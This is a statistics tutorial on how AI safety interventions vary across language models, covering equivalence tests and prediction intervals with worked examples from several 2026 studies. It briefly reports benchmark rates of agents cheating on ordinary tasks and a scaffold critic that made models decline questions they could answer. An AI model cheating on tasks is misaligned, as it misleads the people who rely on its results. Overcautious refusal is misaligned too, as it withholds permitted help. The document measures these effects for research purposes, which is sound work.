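Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, ran this kind of test on six models acting as agents. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which the agent is about to take some action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ only in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. A model's sensitivity is the percentage of safe cases in which it takes the action minus the percentage of unsafe cases in which it does, so a model that ignores the fact has a sensitivity of zero.

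The researchers then tested two changes to the instructions in all four combinations. One was a checkpoint notice, which told the model that it was only making a decision and that no tool would run. The other restricted the model to taking the proposed action or stopping. The table shows the effect of each on sensitivity, in percentage points.

| Model | Adding the checkpoint notice | Restricting the options |
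|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral | +10.9 | −4.3 |
| Gemma | +16.4 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek | +11.1 | +20.4 |
| GLM | +29.3 | +3.7 |
| MiniMax | +8.4 | −0.4 |

The checkpoint notice helped all six models. Restricting the options raised sensitivity by 4.3 points on average, but it clearly helped only three models, clearly hurt two and made little difference to MiniMax (95% interval −3.1 to 2.3). Someone who had tested only Qwen and DeepSeek would have confidently recommended restricting the options.

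The effects of the notice and the restriction both differed between models, with highly significant interactions (Wald statistics of 107 and 381, respectively, on 5 degrees of freedom). The results held up when Chen and colleagues allowed for situations built from the same template. Using these statistics in place of Q gives an I² of 95% for the notice and 99% for the restriction. By that measure the two changes look about equally inconsistent, although the notice worked in every model and the restriction did not. Comparing τ with the average effect shows the difference more clearly. For the restriction, τ is about 10 points, more than twice the average effect, while for the notice it is 5 to 8 points, depending on the estimator, against an average of 15.

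### A clinical prompt with very different effects in four models

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a wrapper, a set of instructions placed around a medical question. The model had to list the available and missing evidence, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it did not. Afrasyab measured unsafe overconfidence, which roughly means making a definite recommendation on insufficient evidence without a warning or a request for more information. Four models answered the same 300 questions both with a standard prompt and with the wrapper.

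| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, wrapper | Fall (points) | Relative fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 | 74% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 | 37% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 | 42% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | 53% | 0.44 |

The wrapper significantly reduced unsafe answers in all four models. A logistic regression that allowed for repeated use of each question gave strong evidence against a constant effect (Wald statistic 52.2, p < 0.001), and Afrasyab advises against pooling the four results into one headline number. A rough calculation puts τ at about 16 percentage points, with a Q-profile interval from 8 to 58. The effect clearly differs between models, but four models are too few to put a useful upper limit on how much.

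Some of these differences may come from the AI judge that labelled the answers. When a second judge from another developer labelled the same answers, the wrapper's average benefit was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The first judge labelled more answers unsafe than the second did, by 54 points for Gemini but only about 5 points for Grok. A judge that is stricter with some models than with others creates heterogeneity that neither Q nor an interaction test can separate from real differences in how models respond. Doctors reviewed 46 answers on which the judges disagreed and agreed with the milder judge on all of them.

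The wrapper's harms varied between models even more than its benefits. On cases where the evidence was complete, it lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 percentage points in GPT-5.5, 7 in Claude, 10 in Grok and 58 in Gemini, which mostly stopped giving diagnoses. A single AI judge scored these cases too, so the exact figures are provisional. But a researcher who measured only how the safety outcome differed between models would miss the best reason not to use the wrapper with Gemini.

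### How the scale and the starting rate affect heterogeneity

The ranking of the four models in the clinical study depends on the scale. Gemini ranks second by percentage-point fall in unsafe answers but last by relative fall, while Grok moves from last to second. The odds ratio compares the odds of an unsafe answer (unsafe answers divided by safe ones) with and without the wrapper. GPT-5.5 and Grok have almost identical odds ratios, although their falls in percentage points differ by a factor of three.

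This happens because the models start from different rates, so the same relative reduction produces different reductions in percentage points. Whenever an intervention has some effect and the starting rates differ, the effect must differ between models on at least one of the two scales.

With Claude left out, Q for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok is about 40 on 2 degrees of freedom when the effect is measured in percentage points, which is overwhelming evidence of heterogeneity. When the effect is measured as a relative fall, Q is only about 1 (p = 0.56, in a rough calculation that ignores the pairing of questions). The three results are consistent with the wrapper removing about 40% of each model's unsafe answers, but they do not establish this, because Grok's relative fall could be anywhere from about 17% to 73%. Claude's relative fall is much larger, and Claude is a real exception on either scale.

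Chaimani and Simmonds cite evidence of a similar pattern in medical trials, where ratio measures are considerably less heterogeneous than differences in risk. This is a reason to check the relative scale before concluding that models respond differently, though language models may not follow the pattern.

Starting rates can differ enormously between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The tracker measures models without any added intervention. The last column below shows what would happen if a hypothetical intervention halved cheating in every model.

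| Model | Cheating rate | Fall if halved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 31.4 |

The intervention helps all the models equally in relative terms, but the falls average 9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 13. Using these figures in a bell curve, as in the five-model example, would wrongly suggest that the intervention makes about 24% of models worse. A τ in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret when starting rates vary this much, and the bell curve describes the effects poorly.

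An intervention cannot reduce cheating much in a model that rarely cheats. It can lower Astra's cheating rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a small effect there does not show that the intervention works poorly on Astra. A study would also need about 5,800 independent runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of Astra's rate, compared with fewer than 40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testing mostly models that rarely cheat can therefore produce small, non-significant effects even if the intervention is excellent.

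The right scale depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether an intervention is worth using needs percentage points to estimate how many harmful answers it would prevent. A researcher asking whether the intervention works similarly across models often learns more from ratios. If authors report each model's rate of harmful answers with and without the intervention, readers can calculate either. Authors should still choose the scale for the main test before seeing the data, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the models look most alike.

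Plotting the effect against the starting rate exaggerates the connection between them. If a model's measured starting rate is too high by chance, its measured improvement will also be too large, because researchers calculate the improvement from that rate.

Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal of direction, however. If an intervention raises the rate of harm in one model and lowers it in another, it does so whether the effect is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. Röver and Friede note that medical statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, and call a difference in size alone a quantitative one. In *SameFact*, for example, restricting the options when there was no checkpoint notice raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 9.7 to 42.1 points and lowered Mistral's from 38.2 to 19.9.

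## Testing whether the differences are small enough to ignore

Two language models almost never respond to an intervention in exactly the same way, so researchers who want to call an effect consistent need to show that the differences between models are too small to matter. They can show this with an equivalence test, but not with a non-significant Q. An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, because researchers start by assuming that two models differ by an important amount and need evidence to conclude otherwise.

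The standard equivalence test is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 as a way to check that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original, and Daniël Lakens wrote a primer on it for experimental scientists in 2017. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts it to comparisons of AI training methods.

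### How TOST works

Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, δ (delta), which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Let Δ be the true difference between an intervention's effects in two models. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that Δ is zero. TOST starts from the hypothesis that the models differ by at least δ, and splits it into two parts, one for each direction:

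$$H_{\text{low}}: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_{\text{high}}: \Delta \ge \delta$$

If *d* is the estimated difference and *SE* its standard error, the two test statistics are

$$T_{\text{low}} = \frac{d + \delta}{SE} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{high}} = \frac{d - \delta}{SE}$$

At the usual 5% level, researchers reject the low hypothesis if its statistic is above 1.645 and the high one if its statistic is below −1.645. They can conclude that the models are equivalent only if they reject both, so the larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole test. Because both rejections are required, researchers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

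A simpler way to run TOST is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Knopov and Shvai prove that TOST succeeds exactly when it does. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval along with the margin, so that readers can see the direction of any remaining difference and how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

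In the five-model example, B and E have the closest estimates, 9 and 10 points, and the standard error of their difference is 5.66. With a margin of 5 points, the low statistic is (1 + 5)/5.66 = 1.06 (p = 0.14) and the high one is (1 − 5)/5.66 = −0.71 (p = 0.24). The researchers can't reject either hypothesis. The 90% interval runs from −8.3 to 10.3 points, well beyond the margin on both sides.

Even two models with identical estimates would fail the test, because the interval for their difference would be 0 ± 1.645 × 5.66, or −9.3 to 9.3 points. This experiment could not have shown that any two of the models were equivalent within 5 points, and the researchers could have calculated that before running it.

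### How many requests it takes

Two identical estimates would pass with about 800 requests per arm instead of 230. But estimates move around by chance, so models with identical true effects will rarely have identical estimates. To have a good chance of passing, researchers need a considerably smaller standard error. For a true difference of zero and a desired power π (the probability that the test succeeds), the requirement is

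$$SE \le \frac{\delta}{z_{0.95} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}}$$

where *z* is a percentile of the standard normal distribution. With 90% power and a margin of 5 points, the standard error of the difference must be at most 5/3.29, or 1.52 points. It is now 5.66, which is 3.7 times too large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researchers need about 14 times as many requests.

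That figure holds only if the prompt's true effects in the two models are exactly equal. If they differ slightly, the test needs much more data, even when the difference is well inside the margin.

| True difference (points) | Requests per arm for 80% power | Requests per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 5,100 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 46,000 | 63,000 |

Using the same requests for both models reduces all of these numbers. They fall by half if the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

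Knopov and Shvai began with an experiment that was too small in this way. Knopov had compared two methods of training an image model, with two training runs of each, and scored how well the models told familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods' average scores differed by only 0.006, within the 0.01 margin, but the 90% interval for the difference extended beyond it in both directions, from −0.032 to 0.043. In simulations based on the observed variation, an experiment with two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were equally good. An 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method, or 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.006.

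The number of training runs matters because training the same model again from a different random starting point gives a different result. The same is true of safety interventions that involve training. Sending more requests to one trained model reduces the noise in measuring that model, but not the variation between training runs. If researchers apply a training method once to each of five models, they cannot tell how much of the difference in its effects comes from the models and how much from the particular runs.

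A small pilot study can estimate the variation between runs, but the estimate is often too low. Knopov and Shvai checked this on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. When they used a pilot of five runs per method to plan for 80% power, the main experiment succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variation raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required more runs.

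### Choosing the margin

Any two models pass if the margin is wide enough. For example, B and E would pass with a margin of 10.4 points. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see the data and be able to say why a smaller difference would not matter.

The best reasons for choosing a margin concern the decision that depends on the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how the software around a model affects its safety scores. It used a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Knopov and Shvai judged that a gain of less than 0.01 would not justify switching to a more complicated training method, but they acknowledge that Knopov adopted this margin only when analysing the data.

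The right margin depends on how bad the harm is. If a company receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a difference of 5 percentage points means 5,000 more harmful answers a month. That might be tolerable if the answers are mildly rude, but it would be far too many if they help people make weapons.

The margin also has to be clearly smaller than the benefit. The prompt in the five-model example lowers harmful answers by 10 points on average. With a margin of 12 points, a model on which the prompt did nothing could count as equivalent to one on which it had the average effect. Even a margin of 5 points is fairly generous, since it is half the average effect.

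Gringras points out that a fixed margin means different things at different starting rates. This is a serious problem for comparisons between current models. Suppose an intervention stopped all cheating in GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's test runs, and had no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. The two effects would differ by only 1.1 points, so with enough runs the models would pass as equivalent within 5 points. A margin for the relative reduction would reveal the difference, but estimating a relative reduction precisely takes a great many runs when cheating is this rare.

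### When only one direction matters

Someone extending an intervention from one model to another usually cares only whether it works much worse on the new one. Researchers can check this with a non-inferiority test, which uses only one of the two one-sided tests. They conclude that the effect in the new model is not inferior if the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference (new model minus old) is above −δ.

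With a 5-point margin and equal true effects, this test needs about 11 times as many requests as the five-model example to reach 90% power, compared with 14 times as many for an equivalence test. It can also succeed where an equivalence test fails. For example, the difference between A and D is 8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 17.3. The researchers could not call these two models equivalent, but they could conclude that the prompt is at most 5 points less effective in A than in D if they had planned this comparison in advance.

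Researchers can also compare each model with a fixed minimum benefit instead of with another model. Suppose a prompt is worth using only if it lowers harmful answers by at least 5 points. The one-sided 95% lower bounds for the five models are 5.4, 2.4, 8.4, −2.6 and 3.4 points, so only A and C pass. All five would need to pass to support a claim that the prompt has a worthwhile benefit in every tested model. Testing for a minimum benefit is often more useful than showing that the effects are equal, because users of model C are no worse off if the prompt works better there than in A.

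Non-inferiority tests also suit side effects, such as the loss of correct diagnoses in Afrasyab's study of medical questions. A researcher could decide beforehand that a loss of more than 5 points is unacceptable and require each model to pass separately.

### Pairs, averages and spread

"The effect was equivalent across models" can refer to the difference between two models, the average effect over all of them, or the spread of the effects, τ. Each meaning needs a different test, and a panel of models can easily pass one and fail another.

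A claim that all the models in a panel are alike requires every pair to pass. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but success becomes less likely as the panel grows. With 3,200 requests per arm and identical true effects, any given pair has a 90% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, but all ten pairs in a panel of five would pass in only about 53% of experiments. Comparing each model only with the next one in a ranking is not enough, because A and B could differ by 4 points and B and C by another 4, which would put A and C 8 points apart.

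*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) tested every pair of chatbots for equivalence. In the study, 47 people rated ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against experts' reference answers, and the researchers converted the ratings into a percentage deviation. Eight of the chatbots had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. The paper reports that all 28 pairs of these eight were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 within 3. The study compared answer quality, but the same method applies to comparing an intervention's effects.

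There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Aledhari and colleagues describe the 5-point margin as pre-specified, but they justify it by comparing it with the much larger gap between the eight chatbots and the best two, which they measured in the same study. Second, they say they used a test for independent samples, but their published confidence intervals imply that the most different pairs would fail such a test, because the 90% interval for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT would reach about 6.6 points. These pairs would probably pass a test that compared the chatbots question by question, because the eight chatbots' scores rose and fell together across questions.

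An equivalence test on the average treats each model as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) ran one across ten models. The paper studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, here to predict where the model will make errors. A simple linear probe and a small, untuned neural network performed equivalently on average, within a margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale. But when Carmichael tuned the neural network's settings for each model, it beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in at least seven of the ten. The equivalence result therefore applies to the untuned network and not to neural-network probes in general.

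An equivalence test on the average can also pass because opposite effects cancel out. If a safety prompt raises the rate of helpful answers by 10 points in half of all models and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, a large enough study would show that its average effect is within any chosen margin of zero.

To show that the effects themselves are similar, researchers need an upper bound on τ. The Q-profile method, which gives a confidence interval for τ, also provides this bound. Researchers look for the value of τ at which the adjusted statistic Q(τ) falls to the 5th percentile of its chi-squared distribution. With five models that percentile is 0.711, so in the five-model example

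$$\frac{66}{16 + \tau^2} = 0.711 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \approx 8.8$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 8.8 points. If the researchers had tried to show that τ is below 5 points, they would have failed (p = 0.19), even though their best estimate of τ is only 0.7 points.

The panel has too few models to support this claim, however many requests are used. Even with unlimited requests and a true τ of only 2 points, five models would give a 65% chance of showing that τ is below 5 points.

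A margin for τ also has to be much stricter than a margin for the difference between two models. If τ is 5 points and the effects follow a bell curve, 48% of pairs of models will differ by more than 5 points. For 95% of pairs to differ by no more than 5 points, τ can be at most about 1.8 points.

### Two scaffolds that were equivalent on average

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is a large and careful example of equivalence testing across models. It shows very clearly how an average can pass while individual models move in opposite directions. Gringras compared asking a model questions directly with using it inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results:

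- **ReAct:** the model works in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, looking mainly for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and then combines the answers.

The study tested six models from six companies on four sets of questions measuring social bias, belief in common misconceptions, refusal of the right requests, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses). Gringras registered the hypotheses and the 2-point margin before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 answers.

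Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. The 90% intervals for the changes from direct use were −1.19 to −0.30 points with ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 points with the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals lie within the equivalence margin of ±2 points, so both scaffolds passed as equivalent to direct use. Both intervals also exclude zero, and both changes were statistically significant, so the scaffolds very probably lowered the average safety score, but by less than the margin. Neither scaffold would have passed with a margin of 1 point.

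Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points and clearly failed the test. The table shows the change in percentage points for each set of questions. Positive numbers mean more safe answers.

| Questions | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | −0.8 (equivalent) | −0.8 (equivalent) | −7.3 |
| Bias | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
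| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Only four of the twelve comparisons on separate sets of questions passed. The multi-agent scaffold's average change of −0.8 points combines a loss of 7.6 points on bias with gains on misconceptions and sycophancy. This average depends on how many questions of each kind the study included. With twice as many bias questions, it would have been about −2.4 points, outside the margin.

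The loss on bias also looks different when the questions are split by whether they give enough information to answer. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on questions without enough information from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The critic apparently made the models too cautious, so they declined to name a person even when the passage identified one.

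The averages also hide differences between models. The next table gives each model's change over all the questions for the two scaffolds that passed, and on sycophancy alone for map-reduce.

| Model | ReAct, all questions | Multi-agent, all questions | Map-reduce, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | No data |
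| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +18.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | +1.2 |

On sycophancy, map-reduce had almost no effect on average. Its 90% interval was −1.54 to 2.07 points, which exceeded the 2-point margin by only 0.07. A slightly larger study could easily have found it equivalent to direct use. Yet on the same questions, Claude gave 16.8 points fewer non-sycophantic answers under map-reduce and Llama gave 18.8 points more, so the average was badly wrong for both models. By a rough calculation, τ is between 12 and 13 points.

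The multi-agent scaffold has a milder version of the same problem. It passed on average, but the estimates for GPT-5.2, Llama and Mistral are all almost 4 points from zero. A similar calculation gives a τ of just under 3 points, with a one-sided upper bound of about 6, so these data do not support claiming that the scaffold changes safety by less than 2 points in most models. Gringras also directly tested whether the scaffolds affected all six models alike and strongly rejected this (Wald statistic 493 on 15 degrees of freedom).

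Gringras calculated the intervals for the averages by resampling the questions, not the models, so they describe the average over these six models only. If the six are a sample from a larger population, the intervals must also allow for the differences between models. Calculated from the six per-model estimates alone, the 90% interval is about −2.4 to 0.9 points for ReAct and −3.2 to 1.6 for the multi-agent scaffold. Neither interval fits within the margin, so the study does not establish that these scaffolds are equivalent to direct use for models in general.

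Some of the damage from map-reduce probably comes from how the study measured safety. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options from the smaller questions. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost on bias and misconceptions, but Llama regained nothing. The cause of the opposite changes on sycophancy is less clear. Models gave more sycophantic answers when their smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Claude's smaller questions mentioned these in 50% of cases and Llama's in 26%, which fits the pattern. But DeepSeek's mentioned them in 58%, and DeepSeek lost only 4.2 points.

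Gringras also tested whether one overall safety score could reliably rank the models, using a reliability coefficient from generalizability theory. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the models' average scores reflected only stable differences between them, and 0 would mean that they depended entirely on the choice of scaffolds and questions. The estimate was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.879). Leaving out the sycophancy questions raised it to 0.58, but the interval still started at zero.

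An interval that wide means the overall score could be anywhere from useless to very good. The interval is based on only five models, because Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. Gringras concludes that a single score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, and recommends testing each model in the scaffold it will use.

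## Predicting the effect in another model with random effects

To say that an intervention will probably work in the next model too, researchers need an assumption that connects the models they tested with the ones they did not. The usual assumption is that the true effects in the tested models are draws from some distribution, and that the next model's effect will come from the same one. Statisticians call an analysis built on this assumption a random-effects model. It splits each estimated effect into three parts:

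$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i \qquad\qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2) \qquad e_i \sim N(0,s_i^2)$$

Here μ (mu) is the mean effect over the population of models, $u_i$ is the amount by which the true effect in model *i* differs from that mean, and $e_i$ is noise from testing the model on a limited number of requests. The true effect in model *i* is therefore $\mu + u_i$. In the five-model example, D's estimate is 6 points below the average of 10. That gap may be part real deviation and part noise, and D's data alone are not enough to separate the two.

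### A fixed set or a sample

If researchers treat models A to E as a fixed set, only the choice of requests makes the average uncertain, and the 95% interval is 6.5 to 13.5 points, as before. If they treat the five as a sample from a larger population of models, the interval has to be wider because the choice of models also adds uncertainty, but the conclusion then covers that population and not just the panel.

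Published intervals often support only the narrower reading. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 radiology questions under six conditions, such as answering unaided or with reference material. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled the 200 questions 1,000 times but kept the same 34 models, so the intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. The interval beside each 34-model average is the mean of the 34 models' separate intervals. Average unaided accuracy, for example, was 73.5%, and the interval of 67.7% to 79.2% around it describes how precisely the study measured a typical single model.

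A fixed reading suits this panel fairly well, because Wind and colleagues chose the models to cover the options for a hospital that wants to run one on its own computers. But the average effect, though correct for these 34 models, is a poor forecast for a 35th. The study counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and stable when the model answered the same question repeatedly. Giving the models a report compiled by an AI research pipeline left the average rate of such answers unchanged at 8.0%, but the rate fell in 14 models and rose in 18.

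Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that psychologists developed, puts a number on the difference between the two readings. It divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources, such as the things being scored, the wording of the instructions and the model doing the scoring. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this on simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, using four versions of the grading instructions. The variance due to real differences between the texts is 1.089. The models also disagree about which texts are better, which adds 0.051 once their grades are averaged, and other sources of error add 0.028. The reliability of the average grade depends on where the disagreement goes:

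$$\text{models as a sample: } \frac{1.089}{1.089+0.051+0.028} = 0.93$$

$$\text{models as a fixed set: } \frac{1.089+0.051}{1.089+0.051+0.028} = 0.98$$

Both calculations use the same grades. Reliability is higher in the second because it measures something narrower, the joint assessment of these three models, so their disagreement doesn't count as error. Similarly, in a study of a safety intervention, τ² is a source of error for a claim about models in general but not for a claim about the panel.

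The tutorial also shows how poorly three models represent a population. Its estimate of how much the models differ in overall strictness is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, an upper limit about 200 times the lower one.

### The average and the next model

For a population claim, researchers need a confidence interval for μ. With few models, a common choice is the Hartung–Knapp method, which takes the standard error from how widely the estimates actually differ:

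$$SE_{HK}^2 = \frac{\sum w_i\,(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(K-1)\sum w_i} \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2+\hat\tau^2}$$

The method then uses a *t*-distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *K* is the number of models. This gives a larger multiplier than 1.96 when *K* is small. In the five-model example, the standard error is 1.82 points and the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval is about 5 to 15 points.

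That interval is for the average effect. A prediction interval is for the true effect in one further model from the same population, so it must also allow for that model's own deviation. Higgins and colleagues proposed the version that most people use:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{SE^2 + \hat\tau^2}$$

With five models, the multiplier is 3.18, so the formula gives 10 ± 3.18 × √(3.3 + 0.5), or about 4 to 16 points. As the panel grows, the confidence interval for the average shrinks towards a single value, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than μ ± 1.96τ, because the effect still varies between models.

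Medical examples show how much a prediction interval can change a conclusion. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) recalculated a review of 12 trials of hospital rehabilitation for elderly patients. On average, rehabilitation multiplied the odds of a better recovery by 1.36, with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.71. The prediction interval was 0.70 to 2.64, so in some hospitals the programme might have no effect or even do harm. IntHout and colleagues argued in 2016 that medical reviews should always report prediction intervals, but many readers still concentrate on the average. When Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used random effects, none had correctly described its main result as an average over differing effects. Higgins says in the lecture *Misunderstandings and misuses of commonly-cited methods in meta-analysis* that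 these analyses are meant to learn about "distributions, not single effects".

The checkpoint notice that Chen and colleagues tested on AI agents raised sensitivity to the relevant fact in all six models, by 8 to 29 points, but a rough prediction interval for a seventh model runs from −7 to 37. The lower end is below zero mainly because the notice worked so well in one model, GLM. Without GLM, the interval would be about 3 to 21. The formula assumes that effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so one unusually large effect widens the interval in both directions. Researchers should look at the individual effects before taking either end of such an interval literally.

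### What happens when the estimate of τ is wrong

The prediction interval of 4 to 16 points relies on an estimated τ of 0.7, but the data are compatible with values from 0 to 11. If τ were 5, the same formula would give about −8 to 28. Some of that width comes from the multiplier of 3.18, which roughly allows for error in τ. Even if researchers knew that τ was exactly 5 and could use 1.96 instead, the interval would still be −1 to 21, so they could not rule out that the prompt makes the next model slightly worse.

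Simulations confirm that the standard interval is too narrow with few studies. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019) simulated 25,000 meta-analyses for each of many settings and counted how often the interval contained the true effect in a new study. In their main simulations, the standard 95% interval contained it only about 90% of the time. Versions that use the Hartung–Knapp standard error did worse when heterogeneity was low, containing it as little as 86% of the time. Their 2021 software paper, *pimeta*, reports that the standard interval was accurate in these simulations only with more than 25 studies and an I² above about 42%. Very few panels of language models include more than 25 models.

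When coverage falls five percentage points short, the failures are concentrated in the experiments that look most reassuring. Suppose the true τ is 5 and researchers repeat the five-model experiment many times. The standard interval would contain the next model's effect about 92% of the time overall, but an interval as narrow as 4 to 16 would contain it only about 72% of the time, because narrow intervals arise when the five models look alike by chance. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when a method has the right success rate on average. For the same reason, a 95% prediction interval from one small panel does not establish that 95% of models have effects inside it.

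Nagashima and colleagues proposed a bootstrap method that does not rely on a single value of τ. It draws thousands of values of τ, favouring those that fit the observed Q, and simulates an effect in a new study for each one. The middle 95% of the simulated effects form the prediction interval. In the simulations, the method's success rate stayed close to 95% with as few as three studies. The method can change a conclusion. Riley and colleagues had calculated a prediction interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for the effect of antidepressants on pain from fibromyalgia, where negative numbers mean less pain, and concluded that the drugs would help in at least 95% of settings. The bootstrap interval for the same 22 comparisons is −0.89 to 0.02, which narrowly includes no effect.

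Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, refine this idea. A confidence distribution contains the confidence intervals for a quantity at every level, from 1% to 99%, and researchers can draw values from it without choosing a prior. The method has three steps, repeated thousands of times:

1. Draw a value of τ² from its confidence distribution.
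2. Draw a mean effect that is plausible given that τ².
3. Draw a new study's effect from a bell curve with that mean and that τ².

In the five-model example, about 39% of the draws in the first step are zero and the rest extend to 11 points and beyond, which gives a prediction interval of roughly 0 to 20 points. This interval summarizes five noisy estimates much more fairly than 4 to 16, and it requires no guess at τ. In simulations with few studies, the method succeeded at least as often as the bootstrap. Its intervals were generally slightly wider, and a little too wide in some settings with low heterogeneity.

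A strong effect can still be clear when the prediction interval is wider. Noma and Schwarzer reanalysed six comparisons of a type of blood thinner with placebo or no treatment for preventing strokes. The usual estimate of τ was zero, and the standard prediction interval for the odds ratio was 0.24 to 0.59. The new method widened it to 0.20 to 0.77, which still indicates a benefit in a future trial. Similarly, if a safety intervention removed most harmful answers in every model of a small panel, the wider interval could still indicate a benefit in another model. It probably would not if the average effect were modest.

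### Priors on τ

A Bayesian analysis can also allow for uncertainty about τ. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of τ was before the experiment, and updates it with the data. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2015) recommends half-normal priors when there are few studies. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it makes small values of τ the most plausible and very large ones implausible. Its scale determines how quickly plausibility falls as τ increases.

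The table applies three such priors to the five-model example, with no prior information about the mean.

| Scale of the prior (points) | Median τ before the data | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the prompt makes the next model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 to 16.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 6.7 | −0.8 to 20.8 | 3.0% |

The data are the same in every row, but the estimated risk of harm is about seven times higher in the last row than in the first. Five models provide too little data to outweigh the prior, so a researcher could make the prompt look safer for the next model just by choosing a narrow prior. Researchers should choose the prior before they see the results and also report the estimate under a wider one.

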